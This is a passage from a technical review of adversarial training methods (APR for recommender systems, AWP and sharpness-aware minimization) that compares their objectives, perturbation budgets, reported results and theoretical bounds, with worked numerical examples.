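The defence stopped nearly all the promotion, except for VBPR on the Baby data. It also made every model less accurate, in some cases by a sixth or more, whereas AMR had improved accuracy. Tang and colleagues tuned ε and λ for recommendation quality, while Xian and colleagues trained for defence, with λ between 1 and 10. The auto-encoder results follow the same pattern, with small perturbation budgets improving accuracy and large ones reducing it.

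Most of the loss in accuracy comes from adversarial training itself, since a version without the coordination was only slightly more accurate. The benefit of coordination varied widely. For VBPR on Clothing, it reduced the promoted item's reach from 0.312% of users to 0.038%, but for MMGCN on Baby it made no difference. Coordination hardly strengthened the attack on the undefended VBPR model for Clothing, increasing the item's reach only from 1.419% to 1.438%. It is therefore doubtful that a stronger adversary explains the large gain in defence on the same data.

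For the defense to work, the training budget had to be close to the attack budget. Under a one-step attack of 10% on VBPR for Sports, the promoted item's reach still grew about 25-fold after training at 5%, but only by a tenth after training at 10%.

### Perturbing towards similar users and items

Moving a user's embedding in the worst direction may take it to a place where no real user would be. In *Directional Adversarial Training for Recommender Systems* (2020), Xu, Chen and colleagues compared one user's ten nearest neighbours before and after an APR perturbation. Only four of the ten remained, which suggests that the perturbed vector may describe someone with different tastes.

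Their method restricts the direction. For each user, it picks one of the 20 nearest users at random and computes the unit vector d that points to her. It moves the chosen item along the line to another item the same user chose, and the unchosen item along the line to another unchosen one. The perturbation is w·d, and the adversary sets only the weight w:

w = ε · g/|g|,

where g is the derivative of the BPR loss with respect to w. With a single weight per vector, this formula allows only two outcomes, a full step of ε towards the neighbour or a full step away from her. Xu and colleagues describe only the first, but the adversary will choose the second whenever it raises the loss more.

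They tested the method on generalized matrix factorization (GMF), a neural relative of matrix factorization, with these results for NDCG@10:

| Training | MovieLens | Ciao | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPR | 0.182 | 0.201 | 0.604 |
| APR | 0.184 | 0.214 | 0.633 |
| Directional, random targets | 0.182 | 0.198 | 0.589 |
| Directional, similar targets | 0.191 | 0.230 | 0.662 |

Directional training beat APR by 4% to 7%. The version with random targets was no better than ordinary training on MovieLens and worse on the two sparser datasets, so the similarity of the targets matters. It is less clear whether the adversary matters, because Xu and colleagues did not include a control that always moves each vector towards its neighbour, regardless of the loss. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from sharing information between similar users and items, which needs no minimax game.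 The study also measured only accuracy, so its results don't show whether the restricted adversary makes a model more stable.

### Attacks with many steps

In 2020, Anelli and colleagues attacked matrix factorization models with more steps than the single one used in APR training. Their attack repeats the update

Δ ← clip(Δ + (ε/4) · Γ/‖Γ‖),

where Γ is the gradient of the loss at the currently perturbed embeddings. The clip function returns every number in Δ to the range from −ε to ε. One version starts from zero and the other from a random point, as in projected gradient ascent on images, but the two did about equally well.

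The table gives NDCG@10 on the LastFM music data, with ε = 0.5 throughout.

| Attack | Trained with BPR | Loss | Trained with APR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2033 | | 0.2421 | |
| One step | 0.1216 | 40% | 0.2147 | 11% |
| 50 steps, random start | 0.0051 | 97% | 0.1106 | 54% |

After about 25 attack steps, the BPR model did no better than random recommendations, while the APR model kept almost half of its accuracy. APR training therefore gave some protection against an attack not used in training, but far less than expected from the one-step test. On ML-1M, one step reduced the APR model's NDCG by 9%, while the multi-step attack, averaged over its iterations, halved it.

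However, the attacks have different budgets, even though ε is 0.5 in both. The single step has an L2 limit, while the longer attack is clipped to an L∞ limit, which lets it move an embedding of 64 numbers up to eight times as far.

The same problem affects the claim that the multi-step attack needs only a fifth of the budget. With ε = 0.1 and 25 steps, it did about as much damage as a single step with ε = 0.5. But 25 steps of length 0.025 can add up to a distance of 0.625, more than the single step's 0.5. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of recomputing the gradient from that of moving further. A fair comparison would project each vector's perturbation back into the L2 ball after every step.

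The difference might be modest at a truly equal budget. In the worked triplet with ε = 0.5, the one-step loss was 0.693 and the worst possible loss was 0.758. But APR's small loss under one step did not show that the model was stable throughout the ball.

Denser data also reduced the damage. Anelli and colleagues repeatedly removed users and items with few interactions from ML-1M. As the share of filled user-item pairs rose from 5% to 14%, the BPR model's loss under the multi-step attack fell from 44% to 29%. APR models varied much less with density. Larger embedding norms could explain part of the density effect, since the models had no L2 regularizer and more interactions per item mean more updates. Anelli and colleagues did not compare the norms.

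### Why popular items receive more positive updates

In 2021, Anelli and colleagues examined what APR does to the range of items that a recommender shows. They began with the size of its updates. In the gradient of the clean loss, the factor ω = 1 − σ(m), where m is the score margin, soon becomes tiny on most triplets. The corresponding factor for the perturbed loss is

ω_adv = 1 − σ(m_adv),

where m_adv is the margin after the attack. On the Amazon data, fewer than 10% of triplets had an ω_adv below 0.1, even after 100 passes of APR training. The perturbed loss therefore keeps producing large updates long after the clean loss has almost stopped.

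Each of these updates raises the chosen item's score for the user and lowers the unchosen item's. Chosen items come from the interaction data, so the updates raise popular items' scores more often than other items'. The algorithm draws unchosen items uniformly from the catalogue. From the sizes of the two datasets, we can estimate how many times each item appears in one pass, counting the top 20% of items as "popular".

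| | As chosen item | As unchosen item |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, popular item | 87 | 30 |
| Amazon, other item | 16 | 30 |
| MovieLens 100K, popular item | 192 | 59 |
| MovieLens 100K, other item | 26 | 59 |

A popular item on Amazon thus receives nearly three upward updates for each downward one, while an average item outside the top 20% receives about two downward updates for each upward one. BPR has the same imbalance, but it hardly matters late in training because the updates are so small by then, whereas APR makes them large again.

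Anelli and colleagues measured this for each group by adding ω + ω_adv when an item was the chosen one and subtracting it when it was not. The total per item was positive for popular items and negative for the rest. The gap between the groups nearly closed in the second half of BPR training and reopened when APR began. This total is a rough guide because it ignores the users' vectors, and an item's score can rise for some users while it falls for others.

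The effect on the top-50 lists was large on Amazon and small on MovieLens.

| | Amazon, BPR | Amazon, APR | Change | MovieLens, BPR | MovieLens, APR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@50 | 0.0656 | 0.0687 | +4.63% | 0.1222 | 0.1260 | +3.15% |
| Share of catalogue recommended to anyone | 99.37% | 90.58% | −8.85% | 71.22% | 71.22% | 0% |
| Average popularity of recommended items | 106.59 | 131.30 | +23.18% | 176.64 | 177.33 | +0.39% |
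| Share of list outside the top 20% of items | 35.4% | 28.3% | −20.10% | 28.9% | 28.4% | −1.67% |

On the Amazon data, about 224 of the 2,549 products no longer appeared in any user's list. Items outside the most popular 20% had received 43% of the ratings, but BPR gave them 35% of the places in the lists and APR only 28%.

Anelli and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller on MovieLens than on the Amazon data because MovieLens is denser, with ratings for about 6% of user-item pairs compared with 0.8%. The imbalance in the data can't explain the difference, since it is greater on MovieLens. Density is a plausible cause, but the datasets also differ in subject and size, and the researchers tuned ε and λ separately for each. Two datasets of 100,000 ratings or fewer, both tested with matrix factorization, are not enough to identify the cause.

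Anelli and colleagues' own 2020 study of multi-step attacks provides some support for the 2021 explanation on larger datasets, each with close to a million interactions. Before any attack, using APR instead of BPR reduced the number of different items in the top-10 lists from 6,220 to 3,847 on LastFM (38%) and from 2,247 to 1,486 on ML-1M (34%). These drops are much larger than the one on Amazon. They fit the 2021 explanation, although a narrower range of items need not mean more popular ones.

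Some of APR's gain may come from recommending popular items more often rather than from modelling individual tastes better. Leave-one-out testing draws its test items from the same interactions as the training data, so most of them are popular, and a model can raise its NDCG by ranking popular items higher for all users. Comparing APR with a BPR model adjusted to recommend equally popular items would help to test this. Popularity cannot explain all the gains from adversarial training, however, because AMR improved most on items with no training interactions.

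Xian and colleagues' 2026 results on the feature-side game are mixed. Before any attack, the unpopular items they selected reached fewer users after UAT-MC training in four of six comparisons and more in the other two. The largest changes were both for MMGCN, where the share of users reached fell from 0.622% to 0.479% on Baby and rose from 0.024% to 0.034% on Sports.

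## 2020: classifiers train against worst-case changes to their weights

In 2020, two years after APR, two groups of researchers began training classifiers against worst-case changes to their weights. One group wanted to improve accuracy on attacked images, and the other on ordinary images. Neither group's paper cites APR, so they probably arrived at the idea independently of it.

### Robust overfitting and flat losses

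In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues (2020) started from the observation that adversarially trained image classifiers resist attacks much better on training images than on test images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ten-step attacks with ε = 8/255. After 200 epochs, it correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. With ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is less than 10 points.

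Wu and colleagues then moved the network's weights in random directions and measured how the loss on attacked images changed. Earlier attempts had used a fixed set of attacked images and found no clear pattern. Wu and colleagues computed new attacks for each shifted network, because an attack designed for one set of weights raises the loss less at another set than a new attack could.

Robustness on test images peaked at epoch 103. Until then, the gap between training and test robustness was small and the loss was flat, meaning it changed little when the weights changed. Afterwards, the loss became sharper as the gap widened. Four other training methods with smaller gaps also had flatter losses. Stopping training early gave the flattest loss but not the best test robustness, because the network had reached only 60% accuracy on attacked training images. A flat loss is therefore useful only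 if the network also fits its training data well.

### One training step of AWP

To flatten the loss directly, Wu and colleagues added a second adversary that shifts the weights. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), has the objective

min over θ, max over Δ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ + Δ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

Each image xᵢ has its own perturbation δᵢ, but all the images share one weight perturbation Δ. Training repeats these steps:

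1. Draw a batch of images and attack each one with ten steps of projected gradient ascent, using the current weights θ.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights. Shift each layer along its part of the gradient to the edge of that layer's budget. These shifts make up Δ.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ + Δ and take the learner's step from there.
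4. Subtract Δ, so that the adversary's shift does not stay in the model.

Together, steps 3 and 4 perform the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + Δ), which applies the gradient computed at the shifted weights θ + Δ to the original weights θ.

Step 2 is the fast gradient step that APR uses, applied to layers instead of embeddings. Taking five or ten smaller steps, or alternating several times between the two adversaries, gave almost the same robustness. AWP adds only about 8% to training time because it needs one more gradient computation per batch, and adversarial training on images already needs about 11, ten for the attack and one for the update.

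### Why all the images share one weight change

A weight change affects every image at once, so it may help some while it harms others, as a shift to a shared item vector does in APR.

For example, a classifier might compute the score x + b, where the bias b is a learned parameter, currently 0. One image has x = 2 and label +1, and the other has x = −2 and label −1. The classifier gets both right by a margin of 2. An input adversary with ε = 0.5 moves each image towards the boundary, which cuts both margins to 1.5. If a weight adversary may then change b by 0.5, it can cut one margin to 1, but this raises the other to 2.

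| Adversary | Margins | Average logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 2 | 0.127 |
| Inputs only | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Inputs, and one shared change to b | 1 and 2 | 0.220 |
| Inputs, and a separate change to b for each image | 1 and 1 | 0.313 |

Wu and colleagues point out that the two maximisations in their objective are therefore not interchangeable. If the search for Δ moved inside the average, each image would get its own weight change. The loss in the example would then be 0.313 instead of 0.220, but no single network could have both of those biases. The order of the search does not affect the maximum as long as all the images share the same Δ.

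### A budget relative to each layer

AWP limits the change to layer l by

‖Δ_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖,

so the budget ε for a layer is a fraction γ of the norm of its weights. With γ = 0.005, each layer can move by half a per cent of its own length.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for a relative limit. First, weights differ in size from layer to layer, so no single absolute limit suits every layer. Second, in a network with rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 does not change any output.

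The smallest such network has two weights and outputs w₂ · max(0, w₁x). The table shows how an adversary can change its output for x = 1 by reducing each weight by either 0.1 or 10%.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Output | After an absolute change of 0.1 | After a relative change of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Rescaled | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |

The two networks compute the same function, but under the absolute budget one looks fairly stable and the other looks completely fragile.

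Under APR's absolute budget, longer embeddings give the same kind of protection. A relative limit would remove it. Consistent with this, AWP's weights in the deeper layers were smaller than those from ordinary adversarial training, whereas APR's embeddings grew on two of the three original datasets.

### What AWP achieved

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks under a 20-step attack with ε = 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photos. The best checkpoint is the point in training with the highest test robustness.

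| Data | Training | Attacked, best checkpoint | Attacked, last epoch | Clean, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Input attacks only | 52.79% | 44.44% | 85.57% |
| | With AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% | 82.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Input attacks only | 27.22% | 20.82% | 56.33% |
| | With AWP | 30.71% | 30.28% | 54.19% |
| SVHN | Input attacks only | 53.36% | 44.49% | 92.18% |
| | With AWP | 59.12% | 55.87% | 93.85% |

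On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy by 10.3 points at the end of training but by only 2.6 points at the best checkpoint, where it also lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.6 points. Most of its benefit therefore came from preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping also limits.

AWP also improved five existing defences on a larger network. Under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks, their robust accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.1 points. Three of the five also became slightly more accurate on clean images.

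Unlike He and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also trained networks with random perturbations as a control. Random noise needed a γ of about 1, as large as the weights themselves, to flatten the loss as much as AWP did at 0.005, so the direction of the perturbation matters a great deal. Noise that large made the network hard to train and reduced its test robustness, while noise with γ up to 0.3 had almost no effect.

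AWP worked best with γ between 0.001 and 0.005. At 0.02, the loss was even flatter and the gap between training and test robustness was smaller, but robustness fell on both training and test images. APR's results collapsed similarly when ε rose above 1.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, used a weight adversary without any attack on the images. Their aim was better accuracy on ordinary data. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) has the objective

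min over θ of [ max over ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ + Δ) ] + λ_Θ‖θ‖₂²,

where λ_Θ is the strength of the L2 regularizer. The budget ε, which Foret and colleagues write as ρ, limits the L2 norm of the change to all the weights together. Sharpness is the difference between the worst loss in this ball and the loss at its centre.

SAM computes two gradients for each update. The first, g, is the gradient of the batch's loss at θ and determines the perturbation Δ = εg/‖g‖₂. The second is the gradient at θ + Δ. The learner multiplies this second gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from θ.

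| | APR | AWP | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary changes | User and item embeddings | Images and weights | Weights |
| What one weight budget covers | One embedding | One layer, relative to its norm | All the weights |
| Loss that the learner minimises | Ordinary plus perturbed | Perturbed | Perturbed |
| Main aim | Better recommendations | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on ordinary images |

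For example, the loss L = 5a² + 0.5b² has two weights and curves ten times as strongly along a as along b. At (0.1, 1), the first gradient is (1, 1). With ε = 0.1, the adversary moves the weights to about (0.17, 1.07), where the second gradient is (1.71, 1.07). SAM's update therefore reduces a, the weight to which the loss is more sensitive, by more than it reduces b.

*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) uses this change of direction to explain why a gradient from one point is useful at another. It reports that the second gradient usually points closer to the worst nearby weights than the first does, so a step against it moves the model away from them more directly. In the example, at a distance of 1 from the starting point, the loss is 4.71 along the first gradient and 5.66 along the second. The highest loss at that distance is 6.60, so even the second gradient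 points only roughly toward the worst weights.

Like APR, SAM leaves out the second-order term that arises because Δ depends on θ. Foret and colleagues tried including it on CIFAR-10. The updates with and without the term pointed in almost the same direction during the first half of training and diverged later, and the version without it had the lower test error. They could not explain this result. Zuo and colleagues, by contrast, found that language models improve when the learner takes the adversary's response into account.

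A stronger adversary did not help much either. Taking five ascent steps instead of one produced perturbations that raised the loss more near the end of training, but test error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 2.77%, and on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 16.72% to 16.60%. Chen and Zhou suggest, based on a simulation with two variables, that a long ascent may follow a curved path, so the gradient at its end can be a poor guide at the starting point. Their version of SAM measures the loss in several directions and steps away from the worst. It beat other versions in their experiments and added less than 2% to the training time of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

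### SAM's results on classifiers

Because SAM needs twice as many gradients, Foret and colleagues also trained the ordinary networks for twice as many epochs and kept the better of the two results. This makes the comparison fairer than most comparisons between APR and BPR. The table gives test error.

| Network | Data | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
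| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| PyramidNet | CIFAR-100 | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet with strong regularization | CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.5% |

SAM reduced the error in every row, but by much less for the PyramidNet that already had strong regularization and data augmentation. It had a larger effect when some training labels were wrong. With 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels changed at random, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and SAM reached 93.4%.

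The best budget was usually between 0.02 and 0.2, and 0.05 worked well without further tuning. Adversarial perturbations gave higher accuracy than random ones of the same length.

Large training runs split each batch among several processors, and each processor can compute its own Δ from its share of the examples. Foret and colleagues found that networks generalised better when fewer examples shared a perturbation. SAM therefore works better with many separate perturbations, even though its objective describes one worst-case change for the whole training set. Sharpness measured on small groups of examples also predicted the gap between training and test error better than sharpness measured on the whole set.

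SAM's absolute budget has the scaling problem that AWP avoids. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) corrects this by measuring each weight's change relative to its size. In the two-weight network above, ASAM reduces both weights by the same percentage, whether they are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1.

*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) compared SAM and seven variants on test data that differed systematically from the training data, such as rotated digits. SAM's average accuracy over four datasets was 3.4 points higher than that of Adam, a standard optimiser (a reported relative gain of 4.76%). ASAM did about as well as SAM. Most of the gain came from one dataset, and SAM used a learning rate ten times as high as Adam's, so the adversarial perturbation may not explain all of the gain.

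### The PAC-Bayes bound

Foret and colleagues derived SAM from a bound on the loss on new data. For a loss between 0 and 1, a model with k weights and n independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − c:

L_new(θ) ≤ max over ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L_train(θ + Δ) + √( [k ln(1 + r‖θ‖²/ε²) + 4 ln(n/c) + lower-order terms] / (n − 1) ),

where r = (1 + √(ln n / k))² is close to 1 for large models.

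The proof first uses PAC-Bayes theory to bound the average loss on new data of a model with random noise added to its weights. The bound is the noisy model's average training loss plus a term for the complexity of the weights. Next, nearly all the noise falls inside a ball of radius ε, so the worst training loss in the ball can replace the average. Finally, the proof assumes that adding noise to the weights does not reduce the expected loss on new data, so the bound also applies to the model without noise. Foret and colleagues expect this assumption to hold at the end of training, but it does not hold for every set of weights.

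A larger budget ε can only raise the worst training loss, but it lowers the complexity term. Suppose a model has 100 weights, its weight vector has length 1, it is trained on 100,000 examples, and c = 0.05. Ignoring the lower-order terms, the complexity term is 0.102 for ε = 0.01, 0.076 for ε = 0.1 and 0.040 for ε = 1.

For large networks the bound gives no useful guarantee. Foret and colleagues note in their proof that the right-hand side exceeds 1, the highest possible loss, whenever ‖θ‖² > ε²(e^(4n/k) − 1). With k = 10 million weights and n = 50,000 images, ε would have to be at least seven times the length of the entire weight vector to avoid this. A perturbation that large could set every weight to zero. In practice, they replaced the complexity term with an ordinary L2 regularizer and chose ε by validation.

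The bound also cannot explain why adversarial perturbations work better than random ones. The proof starts with the average loss under random noise and replaces it with the worst-case loss, which is always at least as high. Wu and colleagues' similar argument for AWP has the same limitation. Schapiro and Zhao extended the theory to gradual changes in the data, but their bound was asymptotically no better than an existing one for training without SAM.

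### Guaranteed limits on weight changes

AWP and SAM use a gradient step to search for a harmful perturbation and may miss the worst one. Tsai and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much any perturbation within a budget can change the gap between two classes' scores. Their L∞ budget allows each weight in a layer to change by up to ε.

If each weight in the last layer can change by at most ε, the gap between two classes' scores can change by at most 2ε‖z‖₁, where z is the list of values entering that layer. For example, if z = (1, 2) and ε = 0.1, each class's score can change by at most 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, so the gap can change by at most 0.6. If the correct class leads every other class by at least 1, these weight changes cannot alter the prediction.

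A change in an earlier layer also passes through the layers above it. In a two-layer network with inputs (1, 2), changing each first-layer weight by 0.1 can move each hidden value by up to 0.3. If the two classes' weights on the hidden values differ by 2 and −1, the gap can change by up to 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9. Each further layer multiplies this limit by a norm of its weights. When all the layers change at once, their contributions add up, and the later ones grow because their inputs have changed too. The limit therefore grows quickly with depth, so in deep networks the guarantee is useful only for small budgets.

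Tsai and colleagues added this limit to the training loss, together with a penalty on the norms of the weight matrices. They included the penalty because their analysis of generalization showed that the additional gap between training and test performance grows with the product of those norms. They tested the method mainly on MNIST, with a four-layer network. Under a 200-step attack on the weights, this network was about twice as accurate as an ordinary one, averaged over a range of attack budgets. It also lost only a third as much accuracy as the ordinary network when they rounded the weights to two bits each. In the same setting, training directly against a multi-step weight attack was not effective at making the network resist weight changes, which AWP's results on image attacks do not measure.

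### Hardware faults

Attackers can change a model's weights without access to its training. Computers store weights as bits in memory, and rapidly reading some parts of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring parts, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that such attacks are practical on the memory of graphics processors, which run most large models. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an attack in which three bit flips, made in software, lowered the score of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to 0%.

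Unlike the adversary in AWP or SAM, this one makes large changes to a few weights, and its budget is naturally measured in flipped bits. Flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128, on a scale from −128 to 127. In a layer of a million weights with a typical size of 30, that is about 0.4% of the layer's norm, which is within AWP's budget of 0.5%. But a gradient step usually spreads the change over many weights. If the whole budget is spread evenly, each weight moves by only 0.15, so training is unlikely to prepare the network for the flip. Tsai and colleagues' limit would cover the flip only with ε = 128 for every weight in the layer, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

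Researchers have nevertheless tried SAM against bit-flip errors. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) cites this work and proposes a defence for language models that needs no retraining.

### AWP and SAM in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still add AWP to adversarial training. *SAFE* (2026) uses it with the layer-wise relative budget to train brain-computer interfaces on data from several sources without pooling it. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), a study of how to fine-tune models that combine images and text, describes AWP as a second adversary in parameter space. *GRAPE* treats AWP as a representative remedy for robust overfitting but criticises it for keeping the network's size fixed. It proposes adding hidden units during training.

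SAM has spread more widely, mainly as a way to improve accuracy. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) describe it as an accepted technique for improving generalization, but say its extra gradient takes too much computation for large language models. Many variants are designed to reduce that computation. Some compute the perturbation only occasionally or for some of the weights, and others reuse quantities the optimiser has already stored. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies SAM to fine-tuning language models, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to training them on human preferences.

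Geetika and colleagues combined SAM with Muon, an optimiser popular for language models. Their method builds each perturbation from the previous step's gradient, so T updates need T + 1 gradients instead of 2T. It also measures the perturbation budget by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a gradient matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, an L2 budget of ε gives diagonal changes of 0.95ε and 0.32ε, while a spectral budget allows ε for both. Their language-model tests used small models, including one with 70 million parameters, so the benefit for the largest models is still unknown.

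The best recent evidence that SAM makes models more stable comes from Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They treat fine-tuning and rounding the weights to save memory as changes to a finished model's parameters. They continued training OLMo-2-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the usual optimiser. The SAM version scored slightly lower on the original benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2), but it lost 40% less of its score when they rounded the weights to four bits, and 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. It showed no such benefit after fine-tuning on music data.

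In smaller models, SAM also reduced the damage from random noise in the weights. Using it throughout training roughly doubled the computation, but Watts and colleagues got much of the benefit by using it only for the last 10% of training, which added about 10%. They also found that higher learning rates, or a shorter final phase of reducing the learning rate, made models more stable in similar ways without an adversary.

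## From 2023: why the game might improve recommendations on unseen data

APR improved recommendations in tests by He and colleagues, but they explained this only in general terms, as a limit on overfitting. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave a more specific explanation. They argued that APR is a form of SAM, so it leads the model to parameters around which the loss is flat, and that such models do better on new data. They also proposed SharpCF (Sharpness-aware Collaborative Filtering), which needs less computation and has no adversary. The link to SAM can be checked mostly by algebra, but researchers still dispute whether flatness improves predictions.

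### APR as a form of SAM

SAM minimises only the loss at the shifted parameters, while APR also keeps the ordinary BPR loss. But the sweep over λ by Chen and colleagues showed no significant difference on four datasets when they dropped the ordinary loss. They reason that the gradient of the perturbed loss already contains the ordinary BPR gradient. The remaining problem is

min over Θ, max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L_BPR(Θ + Δ),

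which has the same form as the SAM objective. If R(Θ) is the sharpness at Θ, the learner minimises L_BPR(Θ) + R(Θ).

The same algebra works for any λ. APR's objective equals (1 + λ)L_BPR + λR, and dividing by 1 + λ gives

L_BPR(Θ) + [λ/(1 + λ)] R(Θ).

Sharpness has half the weight that SAM gives it at λ = 1, 91% of that weight at λ = 10, and 99% at λ = 100. This is why increasing λ has little effect once it is already large. Penalizing sharpness more than SAM does requires a larger ε.

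Raising λ also weakens the L2 regularizer relative to the BPR loss. The working formula from He and colleagues includes the regularizer only once, so dividing the formula by 1 + λ divides the regularizer's strength by the same factor. At λ = 100, the regularizer has about a hundredth of its original strength. A sweep over λ therefore changes two things at once unless the experimenter adjusts the regularizer to match.

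### How the rise in loss depends on the gradient

For a small perturbation, the loss rises by about g·Δ, where g is the gradient with respect to all the parameters. Under a single L2 budget, the worst perturbation is εg/‖g‖, so

R(Θ) ≈ g·(εg/‖g‖) = ε‖g‖.

To first order, the adversary adds a penalty on the length of the gradient. Chen and colleagues base SharpCF on this result.

APR, however, gives each embedding its own budget. The adversary moves each vector v by ε along its own part of the gradient, g_v, and the effects add up:

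R(Θ) ≈ ε Σ_v ‖g_v‖.

For a triplet with score margin m, the sum is (1 − σ(m)) × (‖q_i − q_j‖ + 2‖p_u‖). In the worked triplet with a margin of 1, all three parts have length 0.269 and the sum is 0.807. In the triplet with a margin of 5, where the user's vector has length 2 and the items differ by 2.5, the sum is 0.044. The next table compares this estimate with the actual rise in loss after a fast gradient step.

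| Margin before the attack | ε | Estimated rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.403 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.0044 | 0.0059 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.094 |

At APR's usual budget of 0.5, the estimate is good for the first triplet but less than a quarter of the true value for the second. Most triplets have large margins by the time APR training begins. The gradient penalty therefore understates the adversary's effect on the triplets that BPR has almost stopped learning from.

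The penalty also depends on how many examples share a perturbation. At a minimum of the total loss, the gradient is zero, so a penalty on its length would not distinguish a flat minimum from a sharp one. But the gradients of single examples need not be zero there. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a case with three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best model predicts label 1 with probability 2/3, so the gradients with respect to the score are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, which sum to zero. An adversary can still raise the loss to first order if it perturbs the model separately for each example, but not if it must use the same perturbation for all three. This fits Foret and colleagues' finding that SAM works better when fewer examples share a perturbation.

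### Comparing budgets

Chen and colleagues write APR's limit as a single bound on the whole perturbation, which makes APR appear to match SAM exactly. If each vector has its own limit instead, APR still minimises a worst-case loss, but over a larger set of perturbations.

In the worked triplet, the whole gradient has length 0.269 × √3 = 0.466, while the three vectors' gradient lengths sum to 0.807. To have the same first-order effect, a joint budget must therefore be √3 times the per-vector budget. With V vectors, the factor lies between 1 and √V, and is close to √V when the gradients have similar lengths. A batch of 512 triplets involves up to 1,536 vectors, so APR's per-vector budget of 0.5 can match a joint budget of up to 19.6.

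A budget tuned for SAM is therefore little help in choosing one for APR. A joint budget of 0.5, spread evenly over such a batch, moves each vector by only about 0.013, too little to make APR differ much from BPR.

The two limits also spread the perturbation differently. If two vectors have gradients of length 0.9 and 0.1, a joint limit moves the first by 0.99ε and the second by 0.11ε, while APR moves both by ε. APR therefore perturbs users and items with small gradients more, and rescaling ε cannot remove this difference.

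Chen and colleagues also apply SAM's PAC-Bayes bound to recommenders. The separate limits do not invalidate it, because they allow every perturbation that a joint limit of ε allows. But the bound assumes independent training examples, and BPR triplets share users and items. The bound is also too loose to be useful, as it is for large classifiers. Even if every interaction in the original Yelp data counted as an independent example, the bound for that model would exceed the highest possible loss unless ε were at least 84% of the length of the entire parameter vector.

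### SharpCF: a penalty in place of the adversary

Minimising the length of the gradient directly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. SharpCF instead penalises changes in the model's predictions over time. Its loss for a batch B is

L_BPR + (β/|B|) Σ (ŷ_ui − ŷ_ui,old)²,

where ŷ_ui is the current score of a chosen item, ŷ_ui,old is its score three epochs earlier, and β is the weight of the penalty. Training uses plain BPR for 200 epochs before it adds the penalty.

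Suppose the chosen item in the worked triplet scores 1.28 now and scored 1.10 three epochs ago. BPR pushes the score up with a gradient of 0.269. With β = 0.1, the penalty pushes it down with a gradient of 2 × 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036, so the score keeps rising, but more slowly. With β = 1, the downward gradient is 0.36, so the score falls. In the experiments, β worked best between about 0.1 and 1, and accuracy dropped quickly at about 10.

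Chen and colleagues reach this loss from the sharpness term in five steps:

1. They replace sharpness with ε‖g‖, which is accurate only for small budgets.
2. They multiply this by itself and add similar terms from all earlier training steps. Each term is approximately the fall in the current batch's loss during one step, so the sum reduces to the batch's loss at the start of training minus its loss now.
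3. They square this difference.
4. They replace the start of training with a point three epochs ago.
5. They replace the losses with the scores of the chosen items, because BPR draws new unchosen items each time and the old losses would not be comparable.

The second step has a gap. The sum begins with a term for the current parameters, the only term that contains their sharpness. The final sum omits this term and keeps only the terms for earlier parameters, which the derivation has already described as constants. Minimising what remains would also reward a higher current loss. Chen and colleagues square the difference to avoid this, but squaring changes the objective.

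The penalty is better understood as a way to slow training than as a measure of sharpness, because it is zero once the scores stop changing, whether the surrounding loss is flat or steep.

### Accuracy and the cost of the second gradient

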